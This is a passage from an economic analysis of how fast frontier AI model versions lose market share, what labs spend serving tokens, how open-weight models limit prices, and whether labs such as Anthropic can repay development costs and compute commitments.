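The middle term is close to 1 because the average frontier version had only 1.6 percent of the market in its first year. For such a version, the predicted loss is about 94 percent a year. The separate calculation of who gained the lost share, which uses neither θ nor *g*, puts the loss to competing products at 2.56 log points a year. Measured in log points, the predicted loss is less than 10 percent higher.

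That closeness is partly luck. On the smaller set of versions that Epoch AI's index also covers, the formula gives about 2.3 log points whichever capability index is used. The estimate of θ also fell from 3.2 before May 2025 to 2.6 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that buyers had concentrated on a few top models that differed little in capability. A benchmark score may stand in for qualities that the tests don't measure, such as reliability, although the estimate barely changed when the researchers allowed each developer's general reputation to vary by quarter.

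The formula can also help with the earlier disagreement over whether a lab could stop developing models and support itself with its existing ones. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, a typical leading lab had about 27 percent of the market. If it stopped alone, its share would fall by 2.07 log points, or 87 percent, a year. If all the labs with closed models stopped together, each would still lose 0.53 log points, or about 41 percent of its share, a year to open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run.

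This supports Amodei's later view that a lab can't just keep serving its current models, but only partly supports the idea that the labs could all stop developing new ones and collect profits. The 41 percent figure assumes that open-weight models would keep improving at the frontier's pace, but they might slow down if they had no closed models to learn from.

### Fast in programming, slow in translation

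Versions should lose share faster in uses where demand is more sensitive to capability. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, so Zhang and colleagues could test this. They estimated θ separately for each use and compared the formula's prediction with the actual decline in frontier versions' share of tokens. The table shows eight of the twelve uses, with weekly rates scaled up to a year.

| Use | Share of tokens | Weeks to lose half | Measured decay, log points a year | Predicted decay |
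|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Science | 10% | 15 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Across all twelve uses, the measured decay was on average 0.96 times the prediction, with a 95 percent interval of 0.77 to 1.10. The formula was about as accurate for versions released after May 2025, which were not used to estimate θ, although the interval was wider. The formula is much less reliable for any single use. Versions lost share more than a third faster than predicted in programming, and only about half as fast as predicted in health.

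In translation, frontier models did not lose share during their first year. Zhang and colleagues found that developers kept adopting new versions for many months, which hid any later decline. A frontier version's average share of translation rose from 1.6 percent in its second month to about 3 percent near the end of its first year. Models more than a year old still handled 12 percent of translation tokens in 2026, compared with 0.2 percent of programming tokens. A translation tool that already works well gains little from a better model, whereas a coding agent that fails halfway through a job may gain a lot.

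The predictions depend heavily on which data are used to estimate θ. Zhang and colleagues used tables up to May 2025, which list every model in each use. Later tables list only the fifty largest, and including them cuts θ from 3.0 to 1.9 in programming and to about 1 or less everywhere else. With those values, the formula would predict less than half of the measured decay in every use except translation. They have good reason to prefer the complete tables, because the later ones leave out weak models that few people buy. Still, the order of the uses is firmer evidence than the close match between the sizes of the predicted and measured decay, since programming is the most sensitive use with either set of data.

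Programming also accounts for half of OpenRouter's classified tokens, so the headline rate of 96 percent a year mostly reflects coding models. A lab that sold mainly to translators or hospitals would probably have more time to recover its costs.

### What a lab keeps when a version fades

Zhang and colleagues treat the capability a lab carries forward into later models as a second asset. This includes data, training methods, software and partly trained models. It loses value more slowly because the lab's next version can build on it.

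To estimate how fast the value of a lab's accumulated knowledge declines, the paper looked for months in which a release moved a lab clearly ahead of the average of the five leading developers, and found 47 such jumps. The average lead shrank from 0.51 units of capability at release to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Depending on how a jump is defined, the central estimate of the decline is 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 39 to 50 percent. This estimate is much less certain than the one for model versions. The 90 percent interval for the main definition runs from 0.17 to 1.42 log points, and the lead in benchmark scores is only a rough stand-in for the value of accumulated knowledge. The extra revenue from a jump showed no measurable decline within a year, but that estimate was also very imprecise.

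Official statistics make no such distinction. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the country's national accounts, applies standard depreciation rates to software and research. Zhang and colleagues compare them with their own estimates and with the lives that large technology companies assign to their servers:

| Asset | Log points a year | Value lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model version | 3.2 | 96% |
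| Capability carried forward | 0.5–0.7 | 39–50% |
| Packaged software | 0.80 | 55% |
| Custom software and software made for own use | 0.40 | 33% |
| Research by software publishers | 0.25 | 22% |
| Research by scientific research companies | 0.17 | 16% |
| Servers with lives of five to six years | 0.28–0.33 | 24–28% |

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on development. At the official depreciation rate for software made for its own use, $0.67 billion of value remains after a year. If all the money went into a single version, $0.04 billion remains. If half went into capability that later models can use, and the value of that capability declines by 0.6 log points a year, about $0.3 billion remains.

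No lab discloses how it divides its spending between versions and lasting capability, so Zhang and colleagues tried several splits of OpenAI's $8.3 billion of research computing in 2025. If all of it built versions, 81 percent was upkeep, which replaced lost value in OpenAI's models and know-how, and only 19 percent was growth. If nine-tenths of it built lasting capability, 51 percent was upkeep and 49 percent was growth. The official software rate would have put upkeep at only 35 percent.

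Depreciating a model over the time a lab keeps it in service would also be misleading. Labs publish shutdown dates for old models, and across 141 releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, the median time in service was 16 months. The final shutdown notice came after a median of 11 months, when a version had 2.5 percent of its peak share left and had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. A lab that had capitalised the model and spread its cost evenly over 16 months would have charged only about 69 percent of that cost by then.

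### Customers who cannot switch so easily

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. The averages Zhang and colleagues report imply paid use of about $2.9 billion over the whole period at list prices, less than a tenth of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Its customers are mostly developers who chose a service designed to make switching between models easy. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or another lab's own app.

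Even OpenRouter's customers don't always pick the model with the best score for the money. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a coding test, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Claude was still the most-used model in both coding applications Fradkin examined. Developers may have noticed strengths that the test missed, trusted the brand, or used tools designed around Claude.

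Both of those applications, and two chat applications, used several models at once. That makes switching easier, because an application that already connects to a rival's model only has to send that model more work. But developers still test a new version on their own tasks and adjust their programs before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual shift happens within about five and a half weeks.

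*State of AI* (2026), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than users who arrived later, which it calls a "Glass Slipper" effect. A model can keep these early users while its market share collapses, if nearly all newcomers choose other models.

Demirer and colleagues also studied ordinary companies, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service for July 2023 to June 2025. In a given month, slightly more than half of the firms used a single model. Most of the others gave more than 90 percent of their work to one model, which suggests they were trying out alternatives rather than splitting their work. These firms look much less ready to switch than the applications on OpenRouter.

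Firms that use one model at a time can still switch quickly. When GPT-4o arrived on Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular existing models fell immediately and steeply. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's closed models at the time, so those firms were probably moving from one OpenAI model to another. Business customers can therefore abandon an old version quickly, but the records don't measure how readily they would leave the lab that made it.

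In consumer apps, the lab usually chooses the model, and when it changes the default, most users move to the new version without doing anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect old versions to lose consumers at least as fast as they lose developers. But those subscribers keep paying the same lab, so a 96 percent annual decline in the use of a version would be a very poor guide to how many subscribers OpenAI loses.

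Companies that have tested a model thoroughly and built it into their systems should switch more slowly, but none of these studies measures how fast they do. If they behaved like OpenRouter's legal users, a version would still lose about 80 percent of its share among them in a year. Its share would have to decline at only a quarter of the OpenRouter rate to match the rate that official statistics use for packaged software.

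## Prices, serving costs and the margin on each use

If a model version loses most of its market share within a year, the lab has to make money from it quickly. The lab's margin on each request depends on the price of a token and the cost of producing one. Labs publish their prices but not their serving costs, so outsiders have to work them out from how the chips operate.

### How chips serve a request

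Chips handle a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, they process many of the prompt's tokens at once. Prefill takes about two arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses, so its cost depends mainly on how much arithmetic a chip can do in an hour.

The chips then generate the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. For every new token they have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore decode many requests together in a batch, so one pass through the weights produces a token for each request. A bigger batch makes tokens cheaper, but each customer gets them more slowly.

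Long contexts add a cost that batching can't spread across requests. The context is the text the model takes into account, including the answer so far. The chips store intermediate results for every token in the context and read them back each time they generate a new token. Each request has its own results, so long contexts fill the memory and leave room for fewer requests.

Caching saves prefill work. A coding agent often resends the same long history at every step of a job, and an operator that has kept the intermediate results can load them instead of recalculating them.

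### An estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The rest of this estimate uses assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a large operator in 2026:

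- The operator rents 64 chips at $4 an hour each. Each chip holds 180 gigabytes, reads 8 terabytes a second and performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- In practice the chips reach half of that reading speed and 30 percent of that arithmetic.
- Each weight takes up one byte, and the model uses 100 billion of its weights for any one token.
- The intermediate results take up 0.1 megabytes for each token of context.

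Suppose the operator decodes 1,000 requests at once, with an average context of 50,000 tokens. Because different requests need different weights, the chips read nearly all 3 terabytes of the weights at each step, plus 5 terabytes of intermediate results. At 256 terabytes a second, each step takes 1/32 of a second, so the 64 chips produce 32,000 tokens a second, or 115 million an hour. Renting the chips costs $256 an hour, which works out to $2.22 per million output tokens.

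Processing input costs much less than generating output. A chip that achieves 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second can process 6,000 input tokens per second, at a cost of about $0.19 per million tokens.

The cost of output depends heavily on the batch and the context:

| Requests in the batch | Tokens of context | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 64 | $1.11 |
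| 1,000 | 50,000 | 32 | $2.22 |
| 250 | 50,000 | 60 | $4.72 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 73 | $9.72 |
| 400 | 200,000 | 23 | $7.64 |

At the list price of $10, the margin on output is 89 percent in the top row but only 3 percent for an operator with 100 requests to batch. A lab with many customers can therefore serve the same model far more cheaply than a small competitor. The table also helps explain why speed costs extra. Moonshot charges twice as much for most tokens on a version that runs two to three times as fast, and in this estimate, running 1.9 times as fast costs the operator about twice as much.

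A customer pays 10.8 cents for a request with 49,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The chips to serve it cost 1.1 cents if they are always busy, or 1.9 cents if they are busy 60 percent of the time. At 60 percent, the margin is 83 percent, and it would still be 65 percent if the chips cost twice as much. But the estimate leaves out staff, free users and discounts, and the figures for active weights and intermediate results are guesses.

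### DeepSeek's theoretical margin

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, published a similar calculation based on its own records. Over 24 hours it used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips, to serve its V3 and R1 models. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072. They processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At R1's list prices, those tokens would have brought in $562,027.

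DeepSeek reported a profit margin of 545 percent because it divided profit by cost. As a share of revenue, the margin was about 85 percent.

DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower because V3 was priced lower than R1, use through its website and app was free, and API customers got discounts at night. If customers had paid R1's prices for a quarter of the tokens and nothing for the rest, the margin would have been 38 percent. DeepSeek's calculation also excluded the costs of research and staff. The company moved some chips to research at night, when fewer people were using its models, and counted only the hours the chips spent serving. A company with no other work for its chips would have had to pay for them while they sat idle.

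Zhang and colleagues compared what the developers of 43 open-weight models charged with the lowest price from an outside host running the same weights. If the cheapest host's price is close to the cost of serving, the median developer had a gross margin of 73 percent, while Alibaba's was 83 percent, Moonshot's 19 percent and DeepSeek's 10 percent.

The 10 percent and 85 percent estimates differ mostly because their methods measure different things. A host's price includes its own profit and the cost of any inefficiency, such as small batches, so a developer that serves its model more efficiently earns more than the comparison suggests. If hosts sell at a loss, the comparison could instead overstate the developer's margin. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the market are below serving cost and that private lenders fund the difference.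 High margins are therefore technically possible for a large, busy operator, but that does not prove that a particular lab earns them.

### Cheaper capability, more expensive tasks

A given level of capability gets much cheaper every year, even as the best available result gets more expensive.

Zhang and colleagues estimated what a model with fixed capability, speed and other features would cost on OpenRouter in each week. That price fell by 71 percent a year, halving in under seven months. The list prices of individual versions fell by only 14 percent a year on a simple average, and rose by about 11 percent on an average that gives popular models more weight. Two heavily used models had started at promotional prices. Google more than tripled the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek nearly quadrupled the price of V4 Flash in August 2026.

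The price of a given level of capability falls mainly when labs release new models. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year, so they received most of the gain as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

A price per token can still mislead if a newer model uses more tokens for the same job. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the cost of running whole benchmarks, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. Across all models, the falls were 3.8-fold and 7.0-fold. The OpenRouter figure of 71 percent is a 3.4-fold fall, so the two studies roughly agree on science questions. For software engineering, the data were too sparse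 to rule out an increase in cost.

A lab keeps its percentage margin if its costs and prices fall at the same rate, but its margin shrinks if competition pushes prices down faster. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate these effects, since companies hosting the same weights compete and have little room for a markup. The cost of a given score from those models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and mathematics tests. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4 and better algorithms a factor of about 3. Across all models, the cost fell faster, by a further factor of 1.2 on science and 2.5 on mathematics, which could reflect shrinking margins. These estimates have wide error ranges, but they suggest that lower costs did more than price competition to reduce prices.

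Over the same period, the cost of running the model with the record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning, the working a model generates before it answers. Only five to seven models set records on each test, so the exact rates are uncertain. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

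The price of answering a given question can fall even as the price of solving the hardest problems rises. Suppose a model answers a question for $1 this year. Next year, a newer model answers it equally well for 29 cents, while the best model uses twenty times as many tokens to solve a harder problem, at a price of $6.

A customer who wants the best result therefore spends more each year, even though each level of quality gets cheaper. On the science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending, although the share was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering. Coding agents are also using more tokens per request. According to Zhang and colleagues, their average request on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. At constant prices and margins, this would nearly triple a lab's gross profit per request, but the increase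 would be smaller if most of the extra tokens came from cache, which labs sell at a large discount.

### The limit set by open-weight models

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model. A host pays to serve the model but not to develop it, so it can charge less than a lab that has to recover both costs. Suppose a closed model sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to serve. A host with an equally good open-weight model and the same serving cost could charge $5 and still make a profit. If the lab matched that price, its gross profit per million tokens would fall from $6 to $1, and it would need six times as much use to repay its development cost.

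The lab can avoid this only while its model is better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

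The demand estimates from OpenRouter give a rough idea of what a three-month lead is worth. At the frontier's pace of 1.03 capability units a year, 93 days amount to about 0.26 units. Each unit adds θ = 2.74 log points to a model's appeal, while each log point of price subtracts λ, the sensitivity of demand to price. Buyers are equally drawn to both models when the better one costs more by a factor of

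exp(θ × 0.26 ÷ λ)

Zhang and colleagues could not estimate λ precisely, and their values range from 0.69 to about 2. The better model could therefore cost between 1.4 and 2.8 times as much as the weaker one. With a lead of only one month, it could cost between 1.1 and 1.4 times as much.

Actual prices vary more than that. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Kimi, Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much, and Fable 5.2 costs four times as much. A lab can charge more and accept fewer customers. The calculation also describes an average buyer, whereas someone whose coding agent keeps failing on a cheaper model may pay four times as much for one that succeeds.

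Some customers object to paying a premium. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one who said that some open models "are as good without the price tag". That is probably true for many tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 most of the best-value models at low and middle prices were open-weight, while closed models had the highest scores. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, the cost of a task falls enormously once an open-weight model can do it, but many people still pay for the most capable model, and the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

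Events so far don't support the claim that open-weight models will end high margins. Several major open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, were only two to six months behind the frontier when they were released. Yet Anthropic's gross margin on inference nearly doubled within a year, according to an estimate DeLong reported. Even identical weights can sell at different prices. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the median developer listed its model at 3.7 times the cheapest host's price, though list prices don't show how many customers paid them.

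A more convincing claim is that open-weight models shorten the time a lab can charge a high price for a given level of capability. Hosting is also harder than it sounds, because a model with 3 trillion weights needs a large cluster of chips, and small hosts can't fill the big batches that make tokens cheap. If open-weight models trailed the best models by only a few weeks and large cloud companies hosted them at scale, today's margins would be much harder to sustain.

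### Price cuts and flat-rate plans

Several prices fell in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic cut the price of reading cached input on its top model from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, while leaving input at $10 and output at $50. According to Forkast, Anthropic expected savings of about 25 percent on typical work and up to 45 percent for agents. For example, the cost of one step of an agent's job with 98,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new ones and 1,000 tokens of output fell from 16.8 cents to 9.5 cents, a saving of 44 percent.

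Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October. Artificial Analysis scored it slightly above Fable 5.1 on its main index, and it cost a fifth as much per token. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic then cut its price by 20 percent with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The timing is consistent with a response to competition, but lower serving costs could also explain these cuts.

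Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its third-quarter revenue by $600 million, which is only about 3 percent of what it would have earned from the same use if prices hadn't fallen. By comparison, a price that falls by 71 percent a year falls by 27 percent in a quarter. Most of the improvement in value for money therefore didn't reduce Anthropic's revenue, because customers were paying for better models rather than buying the same capability for less.

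It is harder to tell whether labs sell monthly subscriptions below cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. That July, Anthropic said that one customer on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of model use. If that meant $20,000 at API prices, the lab would have spent $2,000 serving that customer even with a 90 percent margin on its API.

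API prices include the lab's margin, so a subscriber can use tokens worth more than the subscription price without being subsidized, though critics often treat such usage as proof of a subsidy. If the margin is 80 percent, a subscriber paying $200 can use $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices before the lab loses money. At 60 percent, the break-even point is $500. Most subscribers use far less than the heaviest ones, and Anthropic expected the weekly limits it introduced in 2025 to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

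OpenAI's totals also suggest that subscriptions covered their serving costs on average. Its reported inference spending on paying customers was about a third of its revenue in 2025, when subscriptions were its main business. That margin could shrink as subscribers give longer jobs to agents, because their use can triple while the monthly fee stays the same.

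## Whether the money comes back, and the pressure to keep investing

A high margin on each request repays a model's development cost only if customers send enough requests before they leave. Whether they do depends on how fast the model loses customers and how fast the market grows.

### What one version has to earn

Zhang and colleagues used their measurements of how fast versions lose share to write down a condition for payback:

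gross margin × revenue multiple × early run-rate ≥ development cost

The early run-rate is a version's annualized revenue four weeks after release. Multiplying it by the revenue multiple gives the version's lifetime revenue, discounted at 10 percent a year. A version that earned the same amount every week for a year and then nothing would have a multiple of about 0.95. Revenue from real frontier versions falls so quickly that their multiple is only 0.40 in a market that isn't growing. The multiple rises to 0.53 if the market grows 2.7-fold a year, 0.65 if it grows 4.5-fold, and 1.20 if it grows about twelvefold, as OpenRouter did.

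Take a version that costs $1 billion to develop and has a 60 percent gross margin. With 2.7-fold growth, each dollar of early run-rate eventually yields 0.60 × 0.53, or about 32 cents, of gross profit. The version therefore needs a run-rate of $3.1 billion within a month of launch, which means sales of about $260 million a month. With 4.5-fold growth it needs $2.6 billion. The table shows the run-rate needed, in billions of dollars, under other assumptions:

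| Yearly growth of the market | $1 billion cost, 40% margin | $1 billion cost, 60% margin | $1 billion cost, 80% margin | $5 billion cost, 60% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 20.8 |
| 2.7-fold | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 15.7 |
| 4.5-fold | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 12.8 |
| About twelvefold | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

The two middle rows are closest to the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, but they may still overstate what a single model version earns. Zhang and colleagues divided each lab's reported revenue among its versions according to their OpenRouter shares. Over its life, the median version earned only 0.41 years' worth of revenue at its early run-rate, which is about the figure in the top row.

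GPT-5 fell far short of the condition. With a development cost of $5 billion, a margin of 30 percent and 2.7-fold growth, it would have needed a revenue run-rate of about $31 billion, more than twice what OpenAI was earning from everything it sold.

A large lab in late 2026 has a much better chance of earning its money back. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of the year. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so the gross margin was 85 percent, which matches the figure in the press. At that margin and 4.5-fold growth, a $5 billion version needs a run-rate of about $9 billion to recover its cost, or 13 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The 85 percent leaves out the cloud partners' share of sales, so the required run-rate is somewhat higher.

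The hurdle will also rise if development costs increase. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, expects the cost of a leading training run to grow from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. At a 60 percent margin and the growth rates in the two middle rows, the $18 billion run alone would require an early run-rate of $46 billion to $57 billion.

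### Why the condition applies to a series

Labs keep investing despite these figures partly because they rarely develop one version of a model separately from the others. They release several versions from one pre-trained base and reuse data, methods and software in later models.

Suppose a lab spends $0.7 billion on a base model and $0.1 billion on finishing each of three versions, for a total of $1 billion. If the lab stopped after the first version, that version would need a run-rate of about $2.5 billion to repay the $0.8 billion spent, assuming a 60 percent margin and 2.7-fold growth. If all three versions sell equally well, each needs a run-rate of about $1.05 billion, ignoring the delay between releases.

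The second and third versions are worth releasing even if the first one flops, because the $0.7 billion is already spent and each costs only another $0.1 billion. This reasoning is sound, but a lab can use it to justify continuing after every disappointing result, since the next version might always be the one that earns the money back. The only way to tell whether the investment paid off is to compare costs and revenue across the whole series.

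Zhang and colleagues tried a version of that test for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. They compared each lab's revenue after inference costs with the value that its models and know-how lost during the year. Revenue was less than the lost value at both labs, however they divided the spending between model versions and know-how, except when they left out OpenAI's cost of serving free users. They assumed that know-how loses value at least as fast as the upper end of their own estimates, which makes the test harder to pass. The test also predates Anthropic's profitable second quarter of 2026.

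### Anthropic's $901 billion of commitments

A lab that signs contracts for future computing is betting on models it hasn't yet developed. As of its prospectus amendment of 10 November, Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At the end of September, Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, had reported $518 billion of computing commitments that Anthropic largely could not cancel, though that figure may have covered fewer kinds of contract.

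Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of the total to three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimums as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

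| Anthropic's position | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Payments due, October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 |
| Third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a year | 67.8 |
| Third-quarter compute expense, scaled up to a year | 39.5 |
| Future revenue under contract, June 2026 | 10.8 |
| Money on hand before the share sale | 131 |
| Raised in the share sale | 81.3 |

The payments due in the first year slightly exceed a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but they are not the same as a year's expenses. If Anthropic buys chips, it pays for them up front but spreads the expense over the years it uses them. If it prepays for two years of cloud capacity, half the expense belongs to the second year. Sean also points out that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver, so a late data centre postpones the bill.

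Anthropic has enough cash for now. Mowshowitz estimates that it had about $131 billion in October, and it also received nearly all the proceeds of the November share sale, since existing holders planned to sell only 3 percent of the shares. Together, these would cover the first year's payments about three times over, even without any revenue from customers.

Anthropic's ability to meet its later commitments depends on growth. Those commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If its other costs stay at a third of revenue, as they were in the third quarter excluding the charge for donated shares, Anthropic needs about $175 billion of revenue a year to cover the commitments. That is roughly two and a half times the third-quarter rate. Revenue would reach that level by the middle of 2029 if it grew about 40 percent a year, and it grew by more than that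 in the third quarter alone.

By this calculation, the commitments are large but not reckless. However, it assumes that prices hold up and that Anthropic makes no further commitments, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has ordered.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. The $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June, which Kahn takes from the prospectus, equals about 15 percent of the first year's payments and just over 1 percent of the total commitments. Most customers can cut their spending with little or no notice, but so far they have increased it. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it expects its growth rate to decline and that it must expand revenue "rapidly"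 to meet its commitments.

### A forecast that is one year out

Amodei explained the danger of ordering too much in the early 2026 interview with Patel. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold each year. Two more years at that pace would take it to $1 trillion by late 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a lab that believed the forecast would have to order $1 trillion of computing a year long before it had the customers.

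Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The company would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the tenfold growth came a year late. A lab therefore has to order computing capacity for slower revenue growth than it thinks most likely.

A smaller example shows why the two kinds of error are so unequal. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of revenue and must order next year's computing now. Each dollar of revenue requires 60 cents of computing, including research, and 20 cents of other costs. If the lab orders $60 billion of computing, it can serve $100 billion of demand. If it orders $30 billion, it can serve only $50 billion.

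| Growth in demand | Profit with a $60 billion order | Profit with a $30 billion order |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | +$20 billion | +$10 billion |
| Fivefold | −$20 billion | +$10 billion |
| None, because growth comes a year late | −$52 billion | −$22 billion |

A lab that places the smaller order gives up $10 billion if demand grows tenfold and saves $30 billion if it doesn't. If the contract lasts several years, a lab that ordered too much could lose money again in the second year.

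The table does not show what a lab can lose by being too cautious. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a lab with too little capacity may lose customers to competitors, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic planned around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. Demand then grew faster than tenfold a year in the first nine months of 2026. Because it had planned too cautiously, the company had to rent $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing in a single quarter, which hurt its profits but did not put it out of business.

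Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of computing a year would be worth much more to a lab than $300 billion, and Patel replied that it would be if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted some gain but answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also thought that some rivals had not worked through the risks they were taking, though this is a competitor's opinion. Patel's reply describes a real problem, because how much computing a lab should buy depends on how much its rivals buy, and a prudent lab can still lose its customers to a reckless one before the reckless one fails.

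### What the industry as a whole would need

Companies that build data centres face the same risk on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues cite forecasts that the largest American cloud companies would spend more than $500 billion on capital projects in 2026.

A rough calculation shows how much revenue this spending requires. If $500 billion of equipment and buildings lasts five years, replacing it costs $100 billion a year. A 10 percent return on the money still tied up adds about $25 billion, and electricity and maintenance might add $15 billion, so the owners need to charge about $140 billion a year. Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. At that ratio, customers would have to pay AI companies about $240 billion a year for five years to support one year of construction, and about $1.2 trillion a year if construction continued at that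 pace for five years. Some of the spending serves search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud customers, so AI companies would need less revenue than this.

Amodei's own figures imply a steeper rise in spending. He told Patel that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and tripling that every year, and that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that rate, the figure for 2028 would be about 100 gigawatts, which would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. He found it hard to imagine revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before 2030. Yet in the slowest path he considered plausible, revenue in 2028 is in the low hundreds of billions, far too little to pay for that much computing. Builders would probably cut back if they expected such a shortfall, but they have to order much of the capacity for 2028 in 2026 and 2027.

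Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, published a more sceptical estimate in July 2026, based on token use. Announced plans would increase the industry's capacity about 2.6-fold by 2029, while better software and smaller models reduce the data that chips must read from memory for each token by about 30 percent a year. If the number of tokens grows by a factor *x* each year, the demand on the chips is multiplied by (0.7*x*)³ over three years. For that to equal 2.6, *x* must be just under 2, so token use must roughly double every year to keep the new data centres busy.

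| Yearly growth in tokens | Demand in 2029, relative to 2026 | Demand as a share of planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.2 | 45% |
| 2-fold | 2.7 | 106% |
| 2.2-fold | 3.7 | 140% |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4 | 206% |

The 2.2-fold row corresponds to an optimistic Goldman Sachs forecast that token use would grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030. The optimistic and sceptical cases are surprisingly close, since an industry that grows 2.2-fold a year runs short of capacity, while one that grows 1.5-fold leaves more than half of it idle. Matsuoka put the chance of a crash at 25 percent and the chance that demand would absorb everything companies build at 20 percent.

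Matsuoka is sceptical about the quality of the growth. Google reported a sevenfold rise in tokens over a year, but Matsuoka notes that this includes summaries Google adds to search results without being asked. Agents also reread the same text many times, and companies were beginning to cut that waste. Matsuoka thought these cuts, in the second quarter of 2026, had made earlier forecasts too optimistic, but wanted two quarters of new data before deciding.

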